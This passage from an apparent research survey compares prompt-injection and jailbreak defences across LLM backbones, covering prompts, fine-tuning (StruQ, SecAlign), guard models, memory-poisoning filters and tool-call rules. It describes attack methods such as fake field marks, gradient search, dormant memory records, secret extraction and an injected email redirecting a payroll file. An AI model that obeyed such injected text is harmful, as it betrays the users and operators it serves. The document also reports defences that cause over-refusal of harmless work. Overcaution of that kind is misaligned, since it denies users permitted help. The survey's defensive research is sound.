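Niloy and Rahaman corrected the comparison between versions, but they scored the defence runs only with the faulty rule. They included Llama-3.1-8B as a model with a high ASR, but it has the second-lowest ASR of the seven models according to the content judge. Some of the nine successes in its 45% baseline may therefore be refusals, and a defence that only changed the wording of its refusals would appear to lower ASR. This problem is less likely to affect the reminder's result on Mistral-7B, because none of the 80 identified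 refusals came from that model. However, failed decodings may still have inflated its baseline.

Nobody has yet validated the content judge against human labels, and it received only the first 500 characters of each response. It rated 2.6% of all responses fully harmful, so most of the successes it counted were partial. The study ran each prompt only once, although outputs vary randomly between runs. It also did not measure how often the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests.

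### A searched prompt on four models

Some methods of searching for a protective prompt depend on the prompt transferring between models. Robust Prompt Optimization (2024) uses gradients, so it needs a model whose parameters are available. To protect a closed model, its developers searched on open-weight models and used the resulting prompt unchanged. *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) searches without gradients, so it can work directly on closed models. It also measures what happens when the finished prompt is moved to another model.

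Liu and colleagues consider a university course in which a language model grades essays and some students hide instructions asking for full marks. The defence is a prompt that asks the model to look for such instructions. A language model rewrites the attack and defence prompts in turn, based on written feedback about their errors, and keeps the versions that score best. Liu and colleagues ran this search on GPT-4.1-mini with 50 artificial essays, then tested the resulting prompts on 143 real submissions with injections and 100 without. They measured the share of attacks detected.

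| Model that uses the prompt | Starting prompt | Prompt after eight rounds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (used for the search) | 8% | 84% | 76 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1% | 15% | 14 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 62% | 98% | 36 points |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 4% | 39% | 35 points |

With this prompt, Gemini-2.5-flash detected 98% of attacks, more than the model for which the program had chosen the prompt. Much of that detection rate is due to Gemini itself, which detected 62% with the crude starting prompt. The search improved detection on all four models, but the gain on GPT-4.1-mini was more than twice as large as on any other.

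Capability fits the pattern better than model family does. GPT-4.1-nano comes from the same maker and generation as GPT-4.1-mini and did worst, while a Google model did best. The larger model did better in each pair, and Liu and colleagues describe the results in terms of stronger and weaker models. But they also ran the search separately for other models. After four rounds, flash-lite detected 89% of attacks with a prompt made for it, compared with 21% using the GPT-4.1-mini prompt from the same stage. Flash-lite could therefore recognise many injections that it missed with the transferred prompt. GPT-4.1-nano improved too, from 7% to 34%, but stayed far behind, so its main obstacle may well be limited ability.

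False alarms point to the same conclusion. With the transferred prompt, nano and flash-lite flagged essentially none of the 100 honest essays, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 11%. The two smaller models seem to have answered "no injection" almost regardless of the input. With its own prompt, flash-lite was far more sensitive but wrongly flagged 19% of honest essays. A developer who moves the transferred prompt to flash-lite would therefore see no complaints from honest students and could take this as a sign that the defence was working.

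### Behavioural similarity across 82 models

*AEGIS* covers only four models, so it can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of other differences between them. Helm and colleagues studied how a prompt defence transfers across 82 models from 24 providers. Their defence puts one example of a harmful request and a refusal before every user prompt. They chose the best of 220 such examples for each of 23 models, then tested the chosen examples on other models with 550 attacks.

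To measure how similar two models are, they give both the same q queries and convert each response into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning. If u(i, k) is model i's average embedding for query k, the distance between models i and j is

D(i, j) = √[ (1/q) × Σₖ ‖u(i, k) − u(j, k)‖² ].

Two models are close if they tend to give similar answers, regardless of who made them. On average, the transferred example reduced the attack success rate (ASR) less when the models were further apart.

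Similar behaviour is a slightly better guide than a shared provider when choosing which model to take an example from. Helm and colleagues could compare the two for 30 of the target models. When they detected refusals by keyword, an example chosen on the model with the most similar behaviour lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 points, while one chosen on another model from the same provider lowered it by 28.6. The same-provider example did no better than one chosen on a random model. With a language model as judge, the advantage of the most similar model shrank to 0.9 points (22.1 against 21.2).

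The examples also made the models answer fewer harmless prompts. On the models for which the researchers had chosen the examples, the share answered fell from 73% to 41% when measured by keyword, or from 68% to 47% when judged by a language model. On attacks not used in the selection, the drop in harmful answers was about as large as the drop in harmless ones. Much of what transferred may have been a general tendency to refuse, which depends less on recognising an attack than a selective defence does.

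The team repeated the experiment on a single backbone, Gemma-3-4B, with 100 different system prompts. They ran the search on 21 of these, and for ten it selected the same example, which worked well across the rest. A defence text may therefore survive a change in the surrounding prompt more easily than a change of model. Without a defence, ASR still ranged from 22.1% to 79.6% depending on the system prompt.

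### A safety directive at three model sizes

If a model's capability determined how well a defence works, the same defence should work steadily better on larger models. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, provides a small test of this with Gemma-2 27B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model chose one of four actions in each of 30 short moral dilemmas, while its system message instructed it to play a ruthless fictional character. The defence was a directive, placed before the persona, to follow ethical principles and reject such roles. Singh scored the chosen actions from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults, where lower is better.

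He tested each model without further training and in three versions he had trained on a cooperation game with different rewards. The table gives the score under attack, first without the directive and then with it.

| Version | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.265 → 0.252 | 0.246 → 0.270 | 0.155 → 0.173 |
| Game payoff only | 0.275 → 0.251 | 0.279 → 0.240 | 0.155 → 0.160 |
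| Moral reward for actions | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.264 → 0.285 | 0.130 → 0.150 |
| Moral reward for reasoning | 0.125 → 0.107 | 0.288 → 0.277 | 0.151 → 0.160 |

On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the directive improved all four scores, by 1% to 14%. It made two of the four scores worse on Gemma-2-9B and all four worse on Llama-3.1-8B. But when a different attack injected text claiming that an administrator had switched off ethical reasoning, the directive made three of the four 27B versions worse, and the score of the version without further training rose from 0.201 to 0.270.

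Singh also cites earlier work in which a prompt defence reduced the effect of such attacks by 18% to 45% on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The combined results show no steady improvement with size, although the earlier result comes from a separate experiment. No difference in the table exceeds 0.039, while scores for individual dilemmas typically have a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.30, so with 30 dilemmas chance could account for any single change. The study is stronger evidence that the directive had no dependable benefit than that it does harm at a particular size.

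### Prompt defences that helped on every model tried

The results in *INFUSE* are more favourable. Delimiters lowered attack success on all five models that received them. The models share one agent harness, but testing five gives better evidence of transfer than testing one. On a subset of cases in which attacks often succeeded, stronger instructions in the prompt lowered mean ASR from 58.2% to 14.3%, while safety classifiers designed for chat left it at about 44%. Some of the drop to 14.3% might have occurred anyway if the 58.2% comes from the same runs used to pick the cases, because cases picked for unusually high attack success tend to show lower success on a second run.

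The reminder in Niloy and Rahaman's study also helped on both models, though the doubts about scoring apply here too, and the *AEGIS* prompt raised detection on all four. In these cases the defence helped on every model, even where the size of the effect differed. That is useful to a developer who wants an extra layer of protection that takes little effort to add, but it is not enough for one who needs ASR to stay below a fixed limit. The pattern also has exceptions, such as the delimiters in Wang and Zhang's pipeline, which made no difference against injected tool results.

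How much the defence impaired legitimate work also varied between backbones. *INFUSE* reports "substantial but model-dependent security-utility trade-offs" for its prompt hardening, so a developer has to measure utility again after switching backbones, even if the new one resists as many attacks as the old one.

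## Defences trained into the model's weights

Prompt defences rely on how the underlying model already responds to a warning or a delimiter. Training-based defences change the model's weights so that it ignores instructions in untrusted text by default. Researchers usually fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. This produces a new model, so testing it shows how well the training worked on one particular starting model.

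### How StruQ and SecAlign train a model

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, start from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. They teach it to follow instructions and to resist injections in the same training run:

1. A program puts the developer's instruction and the outside data into separate fields. Reserved tokens, symbols that the model meets nowhere else, mark where each field begins. The program deletes any copies of these marks from the data, so an attacker can't forge them.
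2. The researchers take a public collection of instructions, data and good answers, and leave half of it unchanged. In a quarter of the examples, they add an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also add a fake answer and fake field marks, to imitate an attack which pretends that the first task is finished. Examples without a data field stay as they were.
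3. They train the model to give the answer to the developer's instruction in every case.

If x is the whole input and y₁ is the correct answer, the training minimises

L(StruQ) = −log p(y₁ | x).

This loss falls as the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability, but it has no term for the answer the attacker wants. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a weakness, because a language model has so many possible outputs that making one more likely does little to make another less likely.

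SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. In one example, the instruction asks for a Python function, and the data asks for a test of whether a number is prime and then whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer, y₂, is that dinosaurs are extinct. Both come from the public collection, so a program can build the pairs by joining strings, without human labelling. The objective is

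L(SecAlign) = −log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, scales the comparison with the starting model. The loss falls when training raises the correct answer's probability, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises the hijacked answer's. On Llama-7B, SecAlign made hijacked answers far less likely than StruQ did, with an average log probability of about −300 compared with about −140.

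### A new training run for each backbone

A developer can't copy a change in weights to a model with different weights, as they could with a reminder. To use SecAlign on a new backbone, they have to run the training again. The training objective itself includes the starting model, as π₀.

The data format also changes from model to model. SecAlign uses each model's own delimiters, which for Llama-3-8B-Instruct separate the instruction from the data as clearly as two messages in a chat. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, only a single space separates them. Chen and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for their five open-weight models. They warn that a model's performance may drop unpredictably if a developer later uses it with a different prompt format.

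StruQ's results on two backbones show how much the outcome can vary. On both, its training held the success rate of hand-written attacks to at most 2%. The two automated attacks in the table succeeded more often. The first uses a language model to write and refine the injections, and the second uses the defended model's gradients to search for text that works.

| Attack | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
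| Written by a language model | 97% → 9% | 100% → 36% |
| Gradient search | 97% → 58% | 99% → 56% |

The undefended models were almost equally vulnerable, but after the same kind of training, the first attack succeeded four times as often on Mistral as on Llama. The gradient search showed no such gap, so a tester who used only that attack would have concluded that StruQ worked equally well on both models.

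SecAlign lowered the success rate of the strongest automated attack from 89% to 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 97% to 8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The makers of these two models had already trained them to follow instructions, and SecAlign protected them better against such attacks than it protected three base models that the researchers had first trained on public data. Without SecAlign, the two instruct models were not noticeably more secure than the other three, so their baseline attack success rates did not predict this difference. Chen and colleagues suspect that SecAlign worked better on the instruct models because their makers had used richer training data.

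The training requires access to the weights, or to a fine-tuning service that accepts these pairs and this input format. For most closed models, only the provider has that access. Chen and colleagues do not know whether SecAlign's protection survives later fine-tuning, so a developer who adapts a defended model to medical or legal text should test it again, even though its name and family stay the same.

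### One injected instruction or many

The main tests of StruQ and SecAlign added an injected instruction to 208 harmless tasks. They varied the wording around it but nearly always used the same instruction, which told the model to print one fixed word. This makes scoring easy, and the instruction did not appear in the training data, but the tests provide little evidence of how well the defences work against injected requests that resemble the user's real task.

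Chen and colleagues also ran a broader test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with about 9,100 cases that each had a different injected task. Hand-written attacks, which had never succeeded against SecAlign in the main test, succeeded in 6.5% of cases when the injection came at the end of the data, 3.6% in the middle and 11.0% at the start. Without a defence, the rates were 64.0%, 39.5% and 54.7%, so SecAlign still stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded. It was weakest at the start, probably because its training examples had the injection at the end. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in 2.1% of cases or fewer in all three positions, but often because the model failed to answer the legitimate instruction as well.

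Other researchers later tested the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct versions of both defences with varied user tasks and injections. One test set covered seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising, and the other used exam questions. A hand-written attack succeeded against SecAlign in 6% of cases on the first set and 14% on the second, compared with 52% and 46% without a defence. Gradient search succeeded much more often, in 24% and 72% of cases against SecAlign and 80% and 88% against StruQ. The gradient search results come from only 50 and 25 cases respectively, but 72% is far above the 8% in the original test. Adapting the attacks to the two defences raised the gradient search success rates further.

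The re-evaluation also showed that the defences lowered answer quality, which the original tests had missed. Those tests compared each model's answers with an older OpenAI model's, and a judge preferred the defended and undefended versions to the older model about equally often. The re-evaluation compared each defended model directly with its own undefended version, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. SecAlign won 36% of its comparisons and StruQ won 22%.

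That loss depended on the starting model. When the same researchers tested versions trained from the Llama-3-8B base model, SecAlign's win rate was 55% and StruQ's was 48%. On the seven language tasks, SecAlign lowered the instruct model's score from 0.65 to 0.48, but the base version's only from 0.58 to 0.54, which left the instruct model behind. Chen and colleagues advise developers to start from a good instruct model because it should give a better defended one. This result suggests that the advice doesn't always hold, even between two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model.

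The gap between tests was even larger for GPT-4o mini, a closed model that OpenAI reportedly trained to rank instructions by role, which it calls an "instruction hierarchy". Chen and colleagues measured an ASR of 1% with a simple attack and the fixed instruction. In the re-evaluation, a stronger hand-written attack with varied instructions succeeded in 68% and 75% of cases. Both the attack wording and the injected tasks changed, so the variety of instructions explains only part of the difference.

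### Surface cues in the training data

In StruQ's and SecAlign's training examples, the instruction that the model should ignore always comes late in the input. A model could learn to ignore any late instruction and still do well in training. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used harmless input to test for such shortcuts with both defences on a Llama-3 model and a Mistral model.

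For the position test, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked the model for both answers. The table gives results on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. "Unanswered" means they could not find a valid answer in the output, whether or not the model had refused.

| Model | Question 1 unanswered | Question 2 unanswered | Question 1 correct | Question 2 correct |
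|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

Both defences did serious harm on both backbones, but StruQ did much more than SecAlign on Llama-3 and much less on Mistral. A developer who chose SecAlign from the Llama-3 results and then used it on Mistral would have had nine in ten second questions go unanswered.

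Position may not be the whole explanation. The Llama prompt put the second question in a separate field marked as input, much like the field StruQ reserves for outside data, so the model may have been reacting to the field. The Mistral prompt had no such division, so its results are better evidence for a position effect. According to the appendix, the undefended results came from questions asked one at a time, which would make them a less direct comparison but doesn't affect the gap between the first and second questions within a defended model. In a further test with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

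In the trigger-word test, the models had to decide whether 113 harmless prompts were injections. Each prompt contained three words common in attacks. On Llama-3, false alarms rose from 7.1% without a defence to 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. On Mistral, they rose from 2.7% to 15.0% with StruQ but fell to zero with SecAlign. The increases of 40 to 50 percentage points that Li and colleagues highlight come from two separate guard models, not from the models trained with StruQ or SecAlign. StruQ and SecAlign also don't train a model to detect injections, so this test is weaker evidence about their normal use.

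The third test was meant to show whether the defences harm work on topics missing from their training data. On Llama-3, average accuracy over three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. On Mistral, it fell from 23.3% to 12.1% and 10.1%, respectively. However, five of these six averages match those from the two-question test, within rounding, so the apparent effect of topic may largely be the effect of position found in that test. Accuracy on the first question is a cleaner measure of general damage, and on MMLU it fell by 8 to 16 points. Chen and colleagues had found a loss of only 2 to 3 points on MMLU when they applied SecAlign to two base models.

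### Security gained by leaving text out

Ignoring an injected instruction can be a mistake. If a user asks for a translation of an email, the model should translate any commands in the email without obeying them. An ordinary ASR test gives the same score to a model that translates the command and one that omits it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark of 1,168 cases that distinguishes between these two behaviours.

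In one case, the model has to list all the universities in a text that contains an inserted question, "Which state is Stanford University in?" A model that follows the inserted question answers "California". A model that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. The other tasks are counting, translation and editing. The benchmark defines security as the share of cases in which the model does not follow the inserted text, and fidelity as the share in which it does not ignore that text.

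Hermon and colleagues tested 15 base model settings and eight defended variants with different levels of reasoning, for a total of 48 configurations. None did well on both fidelity and security. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B had a fidelity of 96.5% and a security of 47.8%. With a later version of SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3% and its fidelity fell to 71.0%.

The eight variants cover four defences. ISE and ASIDE change how the model represents instructions and data internally, and DefensiveTokens adds a few trained tokens to the input. The table gives the change in percentage points from the same model without the defence.

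| Defence and backbone | Obeyed | Left out | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecAlign, Llama 3.1 8B | −48.5 | +18.4 | +16.8 |
| SecAlign, Llama 3.3 70B | −51.5 | +25.5 | +13.0 |
| ASIDE, Llama 3.1 8B | −43.5 | +17.0 | −10.6 |
| ASIDE, Qwen 2.5 7B | −24.7 | +8.4 | −19.0 |
| ISE, Llama 3.1 8B | −35.1 | +12.6 | +3.4 |
| ISE, Qwen 2.5 7B | −12.9 | +5.2 | −5.5 |
| DefensiveTokens, Llama 3.1 8B | −47.3 | +46.0 | −12.5 |
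| DefensiveTokens, Qwen 2.5 7B | −29.1 | +37.9 | −22.9 |

All eight variants obeyed inserted instructions less and left out more, and DefensiveTokens left out the most on both of its backbones. Omissions increased by different amounts on different models, with ASIDE and ISE causing about twice as many on Llama as on Qwen. ISE also made Llama process slightly more of the inserted text and Qwen slightly less.

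Part of the difference in security comes from the baseline, because undefended Llama 3.1 8B followed 49.1% of the inserted texts and undefended Qwen only 32.2%. Relative to these baselines, ISE still removed a larger share of the successful attacks on Llama (71%) than on Qwen (40%). The study tested each defence on at most two backbones, and both of SecAlign's were Llama models, so Hermon and colleagues' average for each defence rests on very few cases.

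The costs also changed with the task. When the researchers moved the test to agents that read tool results, SecAlign lowered fidelity by 3.6 points on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 12.3 points on the 70-billion one. Whether such a loss is acceptable depends on the product. Hermon and colleagues express this as a threshold: if α is the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, leaving it out is the better choice when

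α > C(omission) / [C(omission) + C(hijack)],

where the two C terms are the costs of each mistake. If a hijack costs nine times as much as a lost passage, the system should drop anything with more than a 10% chance of being an attack. A translation service would set the threshold much higher.

### What four similar backbones can show

InstruCoT, the training method in *Know Thy Enemy*, uses more varied examples to keep the model from learning shortcuts. GPT-4.1 writes injected instructions that range from close to the application's purpose to completely unrelated, and a program places them in different parts of the input. The training also teaches the model to list every instruction it finds and state whether each conflicts with the system prompt before answering. InstruCoT updates all of the model's weights, whereas SecAlign changed less than 0.5% of them.

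On average across the two Llama and two Qwen models, the trained versions resisted 92.5% of attempts to change their behaviour, 98.0% of attempts to extract private information and 90.9% of attempts to produce harmful output. When the same varied training data left out the written analysis, resistance to changes in behaviour was 53.5% for direct injections and 60.1% for indirect ones, compared with 91.5% and 93.4% with the analysis.

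These results are good evidence that the training can work on more than one model family and chat format, but weaker evidence about the next model a developer might choose. Two of the four models, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, are closely related, so the sample is less varied than it may appear. The average could also hide a weak result, since three models at 100% and one at 70% would still average 92.5%. Judging transfer requires the results for each model, which the paper gives in an appendix.

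All four tested models have seven or eight billion parameters, so the results don't directly show how the defence works at other sizes. A larger model might learn the analysis more easily, or it might already separate instructions well enough that the training adds little. SecAlign was similarly secure on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which makes success at a larger size more plausible, but SecAlign is a different defence and those models belong to one family. A model from another maker would differ in both starting behaviour and format. The training and test sets also share three categories of threat, though not the same instructions, so even on the four tested models the rates may be lower for other kinds of attack.

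### Repeating the training on new models

The strongest argument for these defences is that the training procedure can be repeated on a new model, even though the trained weights can't be transferred to it. SecAlign's program takes the new model's field marks and builds the training examples automatically. On Llama-7B, the preference training took about two hours on four A100 processors, far less computation than training a model from scratch. SecAlign stopped every hand-written attack in the main test on all five backbones. By comparison, Chen and colleagues found that a prompt defence with one worked example had an attack success rate of 0.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 45% on Llama-7B.

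Developers can also correct a fault by changing the training data. Hermon and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter SecAlign model further, with examples that ranked processing the inserted text above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it. On editing tasks, which the training data excluded, the share of inserted text that the model left out fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the share it obeyed stayed at about 1%. They tried this on only one underlying model.

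Providers can apply the same kind of training to closed models before release. OpenAI reportedly did so with GPT-4o mini and, more recently, with GPT-6 Astra, which it trained against an automated attacker. Developers who use such a model get the protection without training anything, but they depend on the provider to repeat the training for the next version and to check how much it impairs the model's legitimate work.

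## Detectors, guard models and rules outside the backbone

A developer can add a separate component that inspects the traffic and blocks attacks, instead of retraining each new backbone. The developer may be able to keep this component when the backbone changes, depending on what the component reads. The table lists three kinds, from the most to the least dependent on the backbone.

| Defence | What it reads | What it decides | What to redo after a change of backbone |
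|---|---|---|---|
| Internal detector | The backbone's activations or attention weights | Whether the input contains an attack | Build and calibrate the detector again |
| Guard model | Text, such as documents, replies or proposed actions | Whether to let the text or action through | Test security and utility again, with the same guard |
| External enforcement | Tool calls or replies | Whether a written rule allows them | Test utility again, and security against attacks that the rules permit |

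### Detectors that read the backbone's internal state

As a language model reads a text, it computes lists of numbers called activations, and attention weights, which set how much each part of the text draws on the parts before it. An internal detector applies a small classifier or a threshold to some of these numbers to decide whether the text contains an attack.

A new backbone may have more layers or longer activation vectors, so the old classifier may not accept its activations as input. Even if the sizes match, the same position in a vector can mean something different, because each model learns its own internal representation during training. The developer therefore has to collect new examples, choose which layers to read and set a new threshold. With a closed model, usually only the provider can do this, because outsiders receive the model's text but not its activations.

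*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier tests of Attention Tracker, a detector that reads attention weights. The detector separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks, but missed 69% of attacks in a set built around exam questions. A simple adaptive attack raised the miss rate to 100%. These figures show how much the detector's accuracy depends on the attacks used, but they don't measure the effect of changing the backbone.

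Other detectors observe the backbone's behaviour. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence of the same name, describes one called MELON. It runs the agent a second time on the same tool results, but with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON blocks it, because the tool results must have prompted it. MELON also works with closed models, but its verdicts depend on the backbone's tool calls, so a new backbone changes the detector too.

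### Guard models and the two models to vary

A guard model reads text and returns a verdict, or a risk score that the software compares with a threshold. It can check a document before the backbone reads it, a reply before the user sees it, or a tool call before the software runs it. A developer can keep the guard when the backbone changes, because text has the same form whichever model processes it.

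The system now contains two models, the backbone m and the guard g, and its ASR depends on both. For a guard that checks incoming documents, the ASR is the average over all attacks x of

[1 − b(x)] × s(x),

where b(x) is the probability that the guard blocks the attack, and s(x) is the probability that the backbone carries it out if it gets through. Changing the backbone leaves b(x) as it was, but changes s(x).

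Changing the backbone can change how much a guard helps, even if the guard still detects the same share of attacks. Suppose a guard blocks 90 of 100 attacks. Without the guard, 50 of the 100 would succeed against one backbone. If the guard blocks 45 of those and misses 5, it reduces successful attacks from 50 to 5. Against another backbone, only 10 would succeed without the guard, but these are the 10 subtle attacks that the guard misses, so adding it prevents none of them.

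If the guard checks proposed actions, b(x) also depends on the backbone, because the backbone writes the proposals. Researchers therefore need to test several backbones with one guard, and several guards with one backbone. Many designs make this harder by using the same model as both guard and backbone. In b3, for example, the judge at the third protection level is the same model as the backbone, so replacing that model changes both, and the result doesn't show which one caused a change in ASR.

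### Ten backbones behind the same memory filters

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, changed the backbone and kept the filters fixed. They studied agents with long-term memory, in which an attacker plants a record in one conversation and it takes effect in a later one. Their 1,227 cases are of three kinds:

- Single: one record is harmful by itself, such as a false server address.
- Split: several records look harmless separately but mislead the agent when it reads them together.
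- Dormant: a record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as an instruction to copy the monthly report to an outside address.

The tests covered seven open-weight and three closed models. The main measure, the behavioural corruption rate, is the share of responses that match the attacker's aim. Without a defence, it ranged from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. The table gives averages over the ten models for some of the defences, with accuracy measured without an attack.

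| Defence | All attacks | Single | Split | Dormant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Check for conflicts with trusted records | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| PromptGuard, a small trained classifier | 27.7% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-8B as guard model | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
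| Three code-based checks combined | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The checks on new records substantially reduced corruption across the ten models, but Gao and colleagues report that the relative strength of the defences varied by model family. They present the results for each model only in charts, so it is hard to judge how large these differences are.

The published procedure filters new records and later searches memory without using the agent's backbone, and the guard model is always Qwen3-8B. Each backbone should therefore have received much the same records that passed the filter. If the order of the defences still changed, the backbones probably differed in which of those records they acted on, which is s(x) in the formula above.

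The filters also have to screen each record before anyone knows which task will use it, so split and dormant attacks are harder to catch. A control that rejected every new record reduced corruption to 3.7%, but agents then completed only 2.2% of tasks that needed a legitimate update.

The corruption rates may be somewhat too high. A program scored the responses by comparing their words with the expected answers. In a check against human labels, it flagged all 193 responses that both annotators considered corrupted, but also 63 that both considered ambiguous.

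### A filter for leaked secrets

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes a simple form of external enforcement, an output filter written in ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. The system prompt contained three secrets, and an attacking model made ten attempts per round to extract them, using what it had learned from earlier replies.

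The paper reports that the two configurations with this filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. It also describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000, so 15,000 may be the count for each configuration. The defences that relied on the model all broke when tested alone, and an input check that combined fixed patterns with a guard model broke even sooner, in round 39.

Short tests made some of these defences look much safer than they were. When the developer put security rules at both ends of the prompt, 0.4% of attacks (one in 250) caused a leak over 25 rounds. Over 277 rounds, the rate rose to 3.8%, and the worst leak rose from 0.05 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is full disclosure. Combining every defence except the output filter worked better. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 caused a leak, but none scored above 0.10, whereas a single complete secret would have scored 0.30.

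The filter's perfect score is largely due to how the study measured leaks. The scoring program searched for exact copies of the secrets and of longer phrases, and the filter used the same kind of search to block replies. The paper acknowledges that a secret the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter could pass the filter without being counted as a leak.

The filter can guarantee that no exact copy of the secret reaches the user, whichever backbone writes the reply, but the secret could still get out in another form. That risk depends partly on the backbone's ability to disguise the secret and its tendency to do so.

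The three closed models tested without an added defence all leaked every secret. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Each model attacked itself, so Claude's slower result may reflect a weaker attacker as well as stronger resistance.

### Rules for tool calls on five backbones

A filter can search for a known secret, but whether an agent may send a file depends on the task. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, present a system that checks each tool call before it runs:

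1. It translates the call into a general type of action, such as sending a file, and identifies details such as the recipient.
2. It looks up what the action requires, such as a verified recipient, and compares this with facts established by earlier tool calls.
3. It marks the call as ready, waiting or forbidden. A waiting call lacks a required fact, which the agent may try to find. A forbidden call goes beyond what the user authorised.

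In one example, the user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and an injected email gives the attacker's address and claims that it is already verified. SecureGARD doesn't accept that claim as evidence. A contact lookup returns Dora's real address, and the system forbids the agent's original call, which would have sent the file to the attacker. GPT-4o helped propose some of the rules from training tasks, but the researchers fixed the rules before testing, and no model makes the final decision.

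Xiong and colleagues ran the same rules, tasks and attacks from *AgentDojo* with five agent backbones, and no attack succeeded on any of them. Depending on the backbone, the agent completed 23.4% to 61.4% of tasks when there was no attack and 28.0% to 69.8% under attack. They conclude that security came mainly from the rules, while the backbone determined how much legitimate work the agent completed.

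The defence also reduced utility by different amounts on different backbones. Without an attack, SecureGARD lowered task completion from 67.4% to 58.8% on GPT-4o-mini, but from 87.3% to 61.4% on Qwen3.8-Flash. The more capable backbone lost three times as many percentage points, so a developer can't predict utility under the rules from the backbone's ability alone.

Results from 477 attacked runs on GPT-4o-mini cast some doubt on how much the rules themselves contributed. In 421 of those runs, SecureGARD changed at least one tool result before the agent used it. The agent proposed an action matching the attacker's goal in only 38 of the 477 runs. The rules stopped or delayed such an action in 13 runs, and such an action went ahead in 26 (some runs belong to both groups). None of these actions completed the attack.

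Much of the protection therefore seems to have come from the processing of tool results. In the 26 runs where an action went ahead, the attack may have failed because the agent didn't finish the remaining steps, and another backbone might have finished them. No attack succeeded on any of the five backbones, which suggests that this is uncommon, at least for the benchmark's own attacks. The researchers did not report any attacks adapted to SecureGARD.

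### One agent with three defender models

APEX also checks actions before they take effect, but a defender model helps write and interpret the rules. Before the agent reads any outside text, the defender turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted actions and the permitted sources for each detail, such as a recipient. Code then compares every proposed action with the contract and a record of earlier tool calls. If several recorded values fit, the defender chooses among those the code allows.

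APEX also replaces some values in tool results with unique markers where the task doesn't need the real values. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information that the task didn't call for, so APEX blocks the action.

*APEX* tested three defender models with the same agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each cell in the table gives utility under attack, followed by ASR.

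| Benchmark | No defence | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as defender | GLM-5.2 as defender | GPT-5.6 Sol as defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 73.8% / 17.0% | 80.3% / 0% | 71.5% / 0% | 82.9% / 0% |
| ASB | 71.2% / 59.8% | 85.1% / 0% | 74.6% / 0% | 85.6% / 0% |
| MCPTox | 41.3% / 36.2% | 75.5% / 0% | 67.2% / 0% | 80.9% / 0% |
| MSB | 90.6% / 48.7% | 96.4% / 0% | 97.0% / 0% | 97.1% / 0% |
| SkillInject | 83.3% / 28.9% | 78.9% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 2.8% | 88.6% / 0.6% |
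| SCR-Bench | 91.5% / 86.2% | 99.9% / 0% | 98.7% / 1.2% | 99.9% / 0% |

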